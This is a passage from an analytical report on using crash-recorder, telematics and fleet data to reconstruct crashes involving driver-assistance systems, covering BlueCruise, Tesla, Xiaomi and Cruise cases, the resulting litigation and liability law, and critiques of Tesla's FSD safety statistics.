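A module needs electrical power to save its data after an impact, and later use of the car may overwrite what it saved. In San Antonio, the BlueCruise module saved nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power had prevented it from recording, but police body-camera video showed the car's hazard lights flashing. The lights and the module may have had separate power supplies, so the video does not rule out Ford's explanation. The NTSB could not determine why the module saved nothing. The first people to arrive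 at a crash can help investigators by noting which lights and screens work before anyone disconnects the battery.

The list of sources should include those that had no data, because a missing record can be evidence. In Philadelphia, the airbag module of the broken-down Prius had no record of the crash, although the impact was hard enough to trigger one. The module records only when the ignition is on, so the Prius was probably switched off. Investigators could not get data from some other sources. The Honda in San Antonio was too old for them to download its airbag data, and no commercially available tool could read the Ford's infotainment module. Google did not provide records for the Ford driver's second phone despite several subpoenas.

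Police read the Fords' airbag modules themselves, but reading the driver-monitoring and BlueCruise modules required Ford's help, so a company with a stake in the outcome handled that evidence before investigators saw it. Investigators can limit the risk from this conflict of interest by removing the modules themselves, watching the download and keeping the raw files.

### What each recorder held

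| Recording | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag module, which contains the EDR | Last 5 seconds: 74.7 mph at impact, no pedal use or evasive steering | Last 5 seconds: 72.4 mph at impact, no pedal use or evasive steering |
| Driver-monitoring module | Last 5 seconds: gaze mostly on the central screen; one photograph | Last 5 seconds: gaze on the windshield; one photograph |
| BlueCruise module | Nothing | Last 2 seconds: vehicle ahead, warnings and mode; images of the road |
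| Continuous telematics | About 10 minutes, ending 5 minutes 30 seconds before the crash | Nothing from this trip |
| Driver-monitoring telematics | From 25 minutes to 6 seconds before the crash: mode changes and two alerts | From 16 minutes to 23 seconds before the crash: mode changes and one alert |

Data from the airbag modules showed that neither the drivers nor the cars braked or swerved. The modules also recorded that automatic emergency braking was switched on but had not requested any braking. Investigators need both facts to tell whether a driver turned the feature off or the system did not recognize a hazard. But the modules store nothing about BlueCruise, so the crashes would have looked like two ordinary rear-end collisions to anyone who read only their data.

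The driver-monitoring module saves data only while BlueCruise is on, so a recording was evidence that the system was in use. The module also saved a photograph of the driver two seconds before impact. In San Antonio, the driver's left eye appeared closed and his right eye partly open. According to the gaze record, he was looking at the central screen at that moment, so his eyelids may have been lowered because he was looking down rather than because he was drowsy. Investigators found no evidence of fatigue.

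In San Antonio, the continuous telematics recorded two messages telling the driver to put his hands on the wheel, both when BlueCruise switched from hands-free to hands-required mode. He responded within two seconds each time. His responses support the NTSB finding that he understood the system, but give no information about the last five and a half minutes. The driver-monitoring telematics recorded the two alerts to look at the road during that period, but not what he was looking at instead, or whether he or the car had initiated each mode change.

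### One clock and one timeline

The modules in the car record event times relative to the impact, while the driver-monitoring telematics use clock time in whole seconds. The NTSB aligned the two using a timestamp in the driver-monitoring module, which put the Philadelphia crash at 3:16:11 a.m., while the police report put it at 3:20. The driver's last phone call was nine minutes before the crash by the car's clock, but 13 by the police report. Even after alignment, a timestamp in whole seconds can be wrong by up to a second, during which a car at 72 mph travels 32 meters.

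The car's automatic emergency call is no better a reference. The car began the call about two seconds after the crash but took about seven minutes to complete it. The message gave the car's speed as 64 mph, probably because the system recorded the speed after the impact had slowed the car.

This is the Philadelphia crash on a single timeline:

| Time before impact | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
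| 1 min 26 s | Hands-free mode begins | Driver-monitoring telematics |
| 26 s | The car alerts the driver to look at the road | Driver-monitoring telematics |
| 23 s | Her eyes are on the road | Driver-monitoring telematics |
| 5 s to impact | Gaze on the windshield; no pedal use or evasive steering | Driver-monitoring and airbag modules |
| 2.0 s | A moving car is 71 m ahead and 4.65 m to the right | BlueCruise module |
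| 2 s | The driver is holding a dark object | Driver-monitoring photograph |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | The system registers no vehicle ahead | BlueCruise module |
| 1 s | A car is visible in the lane, about 30 m ahead, with what looks like a person beside it | Forward camera image |
| 0.4 s | The system registers a stationary vehicle 15 m ahead | BlueCruise module |
| 0.2 s to impact | The system requests a collision warning | BlueCruise module |

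Combining the object data with the camera images reveals a failure that neither shows on its own. One second before impact, the stopped car was visible in the camera's image, but the system registered no vehicle ahead.

The timeline also has a gap between 23 and 5 seconds before impact. Although the telematics program transmits data when a value changes, the lack of entries is not reliable evidence that the driver kept facing forward. In the San Antonio data, the driver-monitoring module recorded several glances between the road and the screen in the last five seconds, but the telematics had no entry for any of them.

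### Checking the timeline against physical evidence

Investigators identified the moving car from its position. Two seconds before impact, the Ford was about 64 meters from the stopped Elantra. The moving car was 71 meters ahead of the Ford and more than a lane's width to the right, so it was in the center lane just beyond the Elantra. That position matched the tire marks of a Hyundai Genesis whose driver had swerved around the stopped cars and lost control. The recorded time to collision was 7.3 seconds, so the Ford was closing the 71-meter gap at 9.7 meters per second, or 22 mph. Since the Ford was traveling at 71 mph, the Genesis was traveling at about 49 mph.

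Physical evidence can also correct a misleading recording. The Elantra's airbag module recorded the driver's seat belt as latched, but evidence from the car and the road indicated that he was getting out when the Ford hit. Police photographs showed the belt buckled and pulled tight with nobody under it. The module also recorded that his front airbag deployed 160 milliseconds after the impact. Front airbags do not usually deploy when a car is hit from behind, so the NTSB concluded that the Elantra's collision with the Prius had set off the airbag.

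In San Antonio, neither the Ford driver nor a witness remembered seeing lights on the stopped Honda. Laboratory examiners found a stretched filament in one of the Honda's rear bulbs, which happens when a hot filament is suddenly jolted. The bulb was therefore lit at impact, though investigators could not tell whether it was a brake light or a parking light.

Investigation summaries also need checking. The NTSB report gives the total length of the San Antonio driver's three glances at the road as at most 0.4 seconds in one part and about one second in another. The individual glances add up to one second, so 0.4 seconds is probably the length of the longest glance.

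### What stayed unknown

| Open question | Why the data could not answer it |
|---|---|
| San Antonio: Did the car detect the Honda or request a collision warning? | Only the BlueCruise module stores these details, and it saved nothing |
| San Antonio: How long had the driver been glancing back and forth? | The detailed gaze record covers five seconds |
| Philadelphia: Did the driver receive the collision warning? | The module stores the request, not whether the car carried it out |
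| Philadelphia: When did the Genesis move out of the way? | The BlueCruise module saved only two seconds |
| Philadelphia: Was the driver using an app? | Phone records cover calls and texts, and police could not download the phone's data |
| Both: Was the speed-limit function of the cruise control on? | No recorder in the car stores this |

The timing of the Genesis's lane change affects how much blame the Ford driver deserves for failing to react. At her speed, the curve of the road would have let her see the Elantra for about five seconds, but the Genesis may have blocked her view for part of that time. If her view opened three seconds before impact, the Ford, traveling at 72 mph, was then 97 meters away. It needed about 74 meters to stop under hard braking, which left her 0.7 seconds to react. At the posted 45 mph, she would have had 3.4 seconds to react from the same distance. The NTSB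 finding that she had an adequate opportunity to respond is therefore better supported for a driver at the speed limit than for one at 72 mph.

Investigators can fill some gaps in the recorded data by testing a similar car. These tests show what could have happened in a crash, but they cannot replace a record of it. After a Tesla crash near Spring, Texas, the NTSB (2021) took another car to the site to find out which driver-assistance functions would work there. For the BlueCruise investigation, it had a person in a driver's position hold a phone upright and recorded which gaze zones the monitoring system assigned.

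### The Tesla that hit a house in Katy, Texas

On June 19, 2026, a 2025 Tesla Model 3 reached the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, where traffic had to turn right, but continued straight into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told investigators that FSD, Tesla's Level 2 system, was on and that he had "passed out". According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report dated July 15, he had engaged FSD but overrode it before the crash by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was traveling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

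FOX 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident* gives more of the sequence from court records. FSD switched on the left turn signal at an earlier junction and began to steer left. The driver then allegedly pressed the accelerator, and the steering wheel started to turn right. Within six seconds the pedal was fully down, and the car reached 73 mph. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter.

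If the pedal data are correct, they rule out FSD accelerating to that speed by itself, but they do not show why the pedal went down. The driver might have pressed it deliberately, mistaken it for the brake, or lost consciousness with his foot on it. ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) reports that he tested negative for a seizure, stroke, heart attack, alcohol and street drugs. A brief faint could leave no trace in those tests. Investigators also found that in May he had searched online for phrases such as "Tesla FSD too timid", which shows what he thought of the system but does not establish what he did in June.

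Wheel angle alone does not show whether the driver or FSD turned the steering wheel.

Some reports claimed more than the evidence supported. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, posted that the driver "manually overrode self-driving", which Transport Topics paraphrased as the system not being engaged at the time of the crash. An override does not necessarily switch a system off. Ford's BlueCruise module, for example, records whether cruise control is active separately from whether the driver is overriding it with the accelerator. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* states in its opening summary that the NTSB found the driver, not FSD, had caused the crash. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause in July, and it had published no later findings by early December.

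### The Xiaomi SU7 log

Xiaomi published a log after one of its SU7 electric cars hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, China, on March 29, 2025, killing three students. The car was using Navigate on Autopilot, Xiaomi's highway driver-assistance system, and roadworks had closed its original lane. Gizmochina (2025) gives the sequence as follows:

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
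| 10:27:17 | The driver-assistance system is on, at 116 km/h (72 mph) |
| 10:44:24 | The system detects an obstacle, gives a warning and begins to slow |
| 10:44:25 | The driver takes over, with the steering 22.0625 degrees to the left and braking at 31% |
| 10:44:26 | Steering 1.0625 degrees to the right, braking at 38% |
| 10:44:26 to 10:44:28 | The car hits the barrier |

The log records steering angles to four decimal places but does not show the time of impact to within a second. The warning came between two and four seconds before the collision, as Global Times reported. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* puts the crash three seconds after the takeover, the latest time consistent with the log.

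Whether the driver had two or four seconds' warning matters for judging their response. The car was traveling at 116 km/h at the warning and 97 km/h at the last report, an average of roughly 107 km/h, so it would have covered about 59 meters in two seconds or 118 in four. Stopping from 116 km/h takes about 74 meters under hard braking, so nobody could have stopped in time with two seconds' warning. Four seconds would have been enough only if the driver was braking hard within about 1.4 seconds, roughly half the average takeover time in the experiments described earlier.

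The speed at impact is also uncertain. Gizmochina reports that the car hit the barrier at 97 km/h, but Carscoops quotes a post that describes this as the last speed reported before the collision. If the driver was still braking, the car hit the barrier at a lower speed. The log also leaves out earlier events that are relevant to her attention. According to Fortune (2025), Xiaomi's initial report mentioned alerts issued because she apparently was not holding the wheel.

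### Common errors in reading the data

Knowing only whether the automation was on at impact can be misleading, because control may have changed moments earlier. The SU7 was under manual control when it hit the barrier, but the system had been driving until one to three seconds before. A lawsuit over a Tesla Cybertruck that hit a barrier in Houston in August 2025 raises the same issue. Elon Musk said logs show the driver disengaged the system before the crash, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Fights $1M Crash Lawsuit* (2026). The driver's lawyer, quoted in FOX 26 Houston's *'That's not self-driving'*, said she "tried to take control, but crashed into the barrier".

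Both statements can be true if she disengaged the system by grabbing the wheel to avoid the barrier. Investigators need to establish when she took over, where the car was heading, and whether she still had time to avoid the barrier. The US government's Standing General Order allows for late takeovers by requiring companies to report any qualifying crash in which a Level 2 system was in use within the previous 30 seconds.

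Entries from just after an impact can cause the opposite mistake. In Philadelphia, the BlueCruise module listed the automation as off after the crash and recorded a driver override 0.2 seconds after impact. The crash probably caused both entries, but someone who missed the timing could conclude that the driver had taken over.

Investigators should also distinguish between a command and the car's response. A brake pedal reading, for example, does not show how quickly the car slowed, so they should look for a separate measurement of the result. In the SU7 crash, the recorded speed fell from 116 to 97 km/h over two to four seconds, a deceleration of 1.3 to 2.6 meters per second squared. Hard braking can achieve 7. The difference could be due to gentle braking, a delay in the brakes or a last speed reading taken well before impact.

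Gaze direction alone does not show whether a driver is paying attention. The system rated the Philadelphia driver "attentive," but a photograph showed what looked like a phone in her hand. Investigators should therefore ask for the images behind any such score.

The manufacturer's summary may leave out the information an investigator most needs. An investigator can misread even complete data without the definition of each field. When BlueCruise detects no vehicle ahead, its module records the vehicle type as "moving" by default. An investigator who didn't know this could read a full second of the Philadelphia data as showing a moving car in front of the Ford.

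A company's account can still be accurate. In Katy, the NTSB confirmed Tesla's central claim about the accelerator. The dead woman's family is suing Tesla and the driver, and its lawyers still want the raw crash data to reach their own conclusion. Their request is reasonable, particularly after the dispute over crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*, because a summary that is correct about the accelerator may not cover the steering, the alerts or the state of the driver.

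## Using recorded data to decide who is responsible

A timeline shows what the driver and the car did. To decide who is responsible, a court must also compare those actions with a legal standard, and the law sets different standards for people and products.

| Legal question | What the court compares | Records that help |
|---|---|---|
| Was the person negligent? | Her conduct with that of a reasonably careful person in her position | Gaze, pedals, steering, alerts, and the time she had to react |
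| Was the design defective? | The product with what ordinary buyers expect, or with a feasible safer design | What the system detected, what it did, and the limits its engineers set |
| Was the misuse foreseeable? | What the driver did with what the company could expect drivers to do | Earlier warnings and lockouts, for this driver and for others |

If a driver was negligent and the car's design was defective, a jury may divide the fault between the driver and the manufacturer. The manufacturer shares the fault only if the defect helped cause the harm. Recorded data can seldom establish this, because the answer depends on what would have happened with a different design.

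### The Key Largo crash

*Benavides v. Tesla* raised all three questions. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S after dark on a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Off the highway, the car's cruise control had a limit of 45 mph. McGee overrode it by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 mph, while the car continued to steer. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

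According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but sounded no alert and did not brake. McGee, the driver, agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, which was about 11 seconds away at his speed.

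He testified that he had expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car. He also said he had known that the car was not self-driving, that it would not stop at stop signs, and that driving safely was his job. The Volvo test-track experiments showed that these beliefs are compatible.

In the three months he owned the car, McGee had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot locked him out for inattentive driving. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and switched Autopilot on again. On the final trip, he had already received one strikeout and five audible warnings. These records show that he had plenty of warning, that the lockout was not changing his behavior, and that Tesla could have learned this from data it had.

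### The crash data that Tesla said it could not find

After a serious crash, a Tesla compiles a "snapshot" of video and sensor data, which the company can turn into a video showing what the system detected and commanded. Electrek (2025) reports that McGee's car uploaded its snapshot within about three minutes and then deleted its own copy. This account relies on evidence that the plaintiffs' forensic expert, Alan Moore, helped recover from the car's computer.

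The plaintiffs, Angulo and Benavides's estate, began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla produced the forward camera video and some logs, but said it had never received a snapshot. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla. Tesla then admitted it had held the data all along, and said its server searches had missed it.

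The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the snapshot, trying to destroy it, and persuading a police investigator not to ask for it. They wanted Judge Beth Bloom to enter judgment against Tesla, or at least to treat the defect as proven. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) rejected both requests. Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent, but she did not find enough evidence that it had deliberately tried to withhold or destroy data. She ordered Tesla to pay the related legal and expert costs. The plaintiffs had the data three months before the trial.

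Later coverage has confused this finding with an order from another case. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* says that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations in October 2025, but Electrek's earlier report shows that a different judge made that order, in a case about Tesla's suspension.

Tesla also produced some log data late. According to the plaintiffs, it shows that the radar detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet (107 meters) away, about 3.9 seconds before impact. Hard braking from 62 mph takes about 55 meters, so the car could physically have stopped if it had started braking within about 1.9 seconds of detection. This calculation doesn't establish what an emergency braking system of 2019 should have done.

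The experts could recover the snapshot only because the police had kept the car's computers for five years. Insurers often scrap a wrecked car much sooner. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advises owners to have their insurer keep the car until they know what happened.

### The case for and against Tesla

Midpage's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025) reports that Judge Bloom dismissed two claims and let the claims of defective design and inadequate warnings go to the jury. Tesla had won an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking. *Benavides* was the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the victim was a third party, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

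Florida has two tests for a defective design. A design fails the first if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in intended or reasonably foreseeable use. It fails the second if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product was unreasonably unsafe without it. Under both tests, the standard is the state of the art when the product was made. The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked three features, and Tesla (2025) answered each point in its motion to overturn the verdict.

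| Missing feature | The plaintiffs' argument | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on where Autopilot works | The manual said to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car allowed it here | Of more than 70 models with driver assistance in 2019, only one had such a limit, and it was a hands-free system |
| Better driver monitoring | Repeated strikeouts had not made McGee attentive | Only four cars had driver-facing cameras, and the sensor detected his hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds |
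| Braking or a warning for the Tahoe | The car had detected it | Systems of the time responded only to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, and the detection came from a data-gathering mode that could not brake |

Tesla argued more broadly that McGee alone caused the crash. It pointed out that his foot was on the accelerator and that, in its tests, none of the top-rated cars of 2019 could have avoided the collision. It said a better manual would not have helped because he had never read the one he had. Tesla also argued that it had no duty to warn of a danger as obvious as speeding through a stop sign while feeling around for a phone.

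The company counted one audible and four visual warnings in the 75 seconds before the crash. The court's earlier summary of the evidence includes a visual alert, 66 seconds before impact, that cruise control would not brake. It lists no further alert until Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before impact. If both accounts are right, most of those warnings came more than a minute before the crash, too early to help McGee with the junction.

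Business groups supported Tesla on appeal. In its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that the verdict punishes a company for adding a safety feature without adding several more, so the safest legal choice would be to offer no driver assistance. It also warns that braking for objects outside the lane would cause more false braking.

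Tesla's case is strongest on braking, because Moore never concluded that emergency braking should have activated and the plaintiffs named no car from that year that would have stopped. Its case is weaker on where Autopilot should be allowed to operate. The car already applied a lower speed limit on this kind of road, so it could evidently distinguish the road from a highway. The NTSB had also recommended in 2017 that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Few companies had done so, but a common practice is not always a reasonable one.

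Even so, a restriction might not have prevented the crash. Mary Cummings, another of the plaintiffs' experts, thought McGee was complacent because he believed the car would cover for him, but she conceded that he might have been just as distracted without Autopilot. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without using Autopilot.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was $42.6 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. In February 2026 Bloom upheld the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

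Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of all three states support Tesla. Bloom had found that Tesla did not deliberately conceal the missing data, and she ruled during the trial that its handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages. But she let the plaintiffs argue that this handling showed "consciousness of guilt" about the defects. Tesla argues on appeal, among other things, that this inflamed the jury, an objection it also made to Bloom. The objection is serious, because losing a file in 2019 or failing to find it in 2023 does not make a car's design worse.

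The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, challenges only the punitive damages. It points out that the plaintiffs won under strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, while Florida allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. In another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in 2025. Florida also caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages in most cases. Bloom applied the cap to the full $129 million, and Tesla's supporters would apply it only to Tesla's share.

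| Possible outcome of the appeal | What Tesla would pay |
|---|---|
| The court upholds the judgment | $242.6 million |
| It applies the cap to Tesla's share | $170.3 million |
| It limits punitive damages to the size of Tesla's share | $85.1 million |
| It removes punitive damages | $42.6 million |
| It finds Tesla not liable | Nothing |

The court could also order a new trial. No decision had been reported by early December 2026. Tesla has settled other cases, including one in September over another Autopilot death, as Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports. Settlements compensate families sooner, but the crash data may then never become public.

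### The prosecution of the Uber operator

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber over the 2018 crash in Tempe. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The cabin video and the streaming service's records made the case against her easy to understand. Her defense said she was only listening to the show and was looking at work messages on another phone. Uber's decisions, such as removing the second operator and delaying braking by one second, were at least as well documented. But many people made those decisions over many months, which made it harder to base a criminal charge on them.

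### What Cruise left out

A complete recording helps only if the company discloses what is on it. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled toward the curb, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet.

Cruise had video of all this. At meetings with regulators the next day, its staff tried to play the video over a poor internet connection and did not mention the dragging, according to the law firm Cruise hired to investigate. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. California's DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24.

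In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted filing a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. Cruise's omission was worse than Tesla's failure to find its snapshot, because Cruise staff knew about the dragging. In both cases, though, outsiders at first had to rely on the company's account of data it held.

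### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish offers an explanation for outcomes like the one in Tempe. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The operator is the most visible person involved but may have had little real control. Her examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and left confused pilots to fly the plane.

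The Tempe prosecution fits her description in one respect. Only the operator faced charges, although her employer had designed the job and knew that operators used their phones. But the operator had real control, because she had a brake pedal, a steering wheel and probably enough time to use them.

*Benavides* fits less well, because the jury gave the driver, McGee, most of the fault but also ordered Tesla to pay a very large sum. That result took four years of litigation and experts who could recover data that Tesla said it did not have. Without those experts, the case might have rested largely on McGee's words to the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." The Cruise taxi had nobody in the driver's seat to blame, and regulators dealt with the company directly.

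Defenders of the present rules reply that supervisors accept a clear duty. McGee did, and his car repeated the instruction each time he switched on Autosteer. This argument is strong when a driver chooses to pick up a phone, but weak when a driver has watched the road faithfully for an hour and reacts a second late, because people cannot stay perfectly vigilant, even if they have agreed to. Records of gaze, alerts and available time can help a court tell these cases apart. The driver's agreement also does not settle what the carmaker owes to bystanders such as Benavides and Angulo, who had made no such agreement.

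### Laws that assign responsibility in advance

Britain and Germany have tried to settle part of the question before a crash happens.

| | UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | German Road Traffic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the driving while the system is on? | The company behind the authorized system; the person in the driver's seat is immune from most offenses that arise from the driving | The person who switched it on still counts as the driver but may look away from the road |
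| When must the person take over? | When the system asks, within a set transition period | Immediately when the system asks, or when it is obvious that it can no longer be used as intended |
| What must the car record? | Regulations will set the details | The time and place of each change of control, takeover request and technical fault |
| Status | The government plans full implementation in the second half of 2027 | These rules have been in force since 2017 |

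In both countries, an injured person can usually claim from the vehicle's insurer without proving who was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The British act also makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information, which addresses conduct like Cruise's.

The German log shows whether the driver or the system was in control but not why the car crashed, since it need not include what the system detected. Companies must delete the entries after six months, or after three years if there was a crash. The *Benavides* plaintiffs sued two years after the crash but did not ask for the data until four years after the crash. Under the German limit, the company could have deleted the log by then unless the lawsuit had led it to keep the data.

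A new European Union directive on product liability is stricter about missing evidence than Bloom was. It covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The claimant does not have to show bad faith, which the *Benavides* plaintiffs could not show.

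Legislators can also shift responsibility away from manufacturers. A Florida bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again.

The British immunity and the German logging rule do not cover Level 2. A British driver using a Level 2 system remains fully responsible for the driving, although the 2024 act restricts marketing that could make drivers think the car is self-driving. For most supervised cars on the road today, courts will therefore still have to divide responsibility after each crash, using whatever data the car saved.

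## Judging from fleet data whether supervised automation is safer

The records of a single crash cannot show whether supervised automation makes crashes more or less common, though they can help a court divide the blame. Answering that question requires crash rates, which measure the number of crashes relative to exposure, meaning how far people drove and in what conditions. A fair comparison must cover the same drivers in the same cars on the same roads, with and without the system, and count the same kind of crash in both cases. Each of the main published comparisons fails to meet at least one of these requirements.

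### How road mix can mislead

Suppose that drivers have 0.5 crashes per million miles on highways and 2 per million in cities, with or without automation. Suppose also that 90% of automated miles are on highways, compared with 40% of manual miles.

| | Highway miles | City miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| System on | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.65 |
| Manual driving | 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.4 |

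The system has no effect on safety, but it appears to cut crashes by more than half. Comparing crash rates separately for highway and city miles removes this false benefit.

The same error can also make a system look less safe. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that the non-highway share of FSD miles rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. At the invented rates above, that shift alone would raise the overall crash rate by about 9%.

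### Tesla's headline claim

In July 2025 Tesla's chief financial officer said that a car on FSD was "10x safer". Electrek reports that by mid-2026 Tesla's safety page listed one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD and one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver, an eightfold gap.

The two figures count different crashes. For its own cars, Tesla counts a collision as major if an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys. For the US average, Tesla divides the miles that all vehicles travel by the estimated number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. Many of those crashes are too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison for Reuters (2026) using airbag crashes on both sides, and the tenfold advantage shrank to about threefold. He said this still did not mean FSD was three times as safe,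 because the comparison had other flaws.

Vehicle age could skew comparisons between Teslas and other US vehicles, because many older cars lack automatic emergency braking. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8, according to figures that Reuters cites. Tesla's own data suggest how large the effect could be. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives one major collision per 855,000 miles for manually driven Teslas without active safety features, which are mostly early models, and about one per 2.2 million miles for manually driven Teslas with them, a 2.6-fold difference.

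Tesla also publishes separate US averages for highways and other roads. The federal data aren't split this way, so Tesla estimates the split from the pattern of crashes among its own manually driven cars, which means these averages are not independent of its own data. Police never hear about many crashes, which biases the comparison against Tesla by making the average driver look safer than she is.

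On June 16, 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's claims. In their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they object to the mismatched crash definitions, the older comparison fleet, Tesla's short time window for attributing crashes to FSD, and its reliance on data that a badly damaged car may fail to send. They ask whether NHTSA has independently evaluated the claims or requested the data behind them, and they request answers by July 6. Reuters had earlier asked NHTSA about the claims, and the agency referred the questions to the Federal Trade Commission, which declined to comment.

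The senators argue that inflated statistics can make drivers rely too much on FSD. Elon Musk also linked safety statistics to driver attention in November 2025, when he told shareholders that Tesla was almost comfortable letting people text while driving and would look closely at the statistics before allowing it. Tesla had not allowed it by May 2026.

### Tesla's strongest evidence

Tesla has a much better comparison than the one in its headlines. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European regulators, compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have emergency braking and other active safety features. It uses one crash definition and separates four types of road. The Dutch vehicle authority worked with Tesla for several months to audit the data. These are the North American figures for January to October 2025:

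| Type of road | Major collisions on FSD | Per million miles, FSD | Per million miles, manual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 142 | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% lower |
| Arterial roads | 29 | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% lower |
| Urban collector roads | 162 | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% lower |
| Local access roads | 49 | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% lower |

With all roads pooled, FSD's major-collision rate is 61% lower than the manual rate. Road mix explains part of that gap, because highways made up 63% of the FSD miles but 46% of the manual ones. If the manual cars had driven FSD's mix of roads over the same distance, they would have had about 750 major collisions. FSD had 382, which is 49% fewer.

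The trend also favors Tesla. On urban collector roads, FSD's rate of major collisions fell by 43% between 2024 and 2025, while the manual rate barely changed. Better software could explain this, but FSD mileage grew about 4.5-fold in the same period, so the drivers and their routes may have changed too. Former employees told Reuters that FSD's miles between interventions, which Tesla displayed on screens in one office, rose and fell without consistent improvement.

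The first figures from European customers look even better. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports 12 collisions in 102 million kilometers on FSD and 627 in 1,296 million kilometers of manual driving, which Tesla presents as 4.1 times fewer collisions per kilometer. Adjusting for the mix of highway and non-highway driving reduces this to about 3.4 times. With only 12 collisions on FSD, the uncertainty from chance alone means the true ratio could be between about 2 and 6.5. These customers had also been using FSD for less than five months, and in the Volvo trial described earlier, two of the three groups of drivers became much more distracted after their first two weeks with a system.

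Tesla also cites 793,000 miles of FSD testing by its engineers in Europe without a collision caused by the system's performance. At the collision rates of manually driven Teslas in North America, that distance would produce fewer than two collisions of any recorded severity, so the absence of such collisions is weak evidence that FSD is safer.

### What the matched comparison leaves out

Tesla acknowledges that its fleet comparison does not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers decide when to switch FSD on, and they often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic. Suppose that hard conditions, such as heavy rain at night, are four times as risky as easy ones, and make up 25% of manual highway miles but only 5% of FSD's. FSD's crash rate would then be 34% lower even if it had no effect on safety, which is three-quarters of the 45% difference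 on highways.

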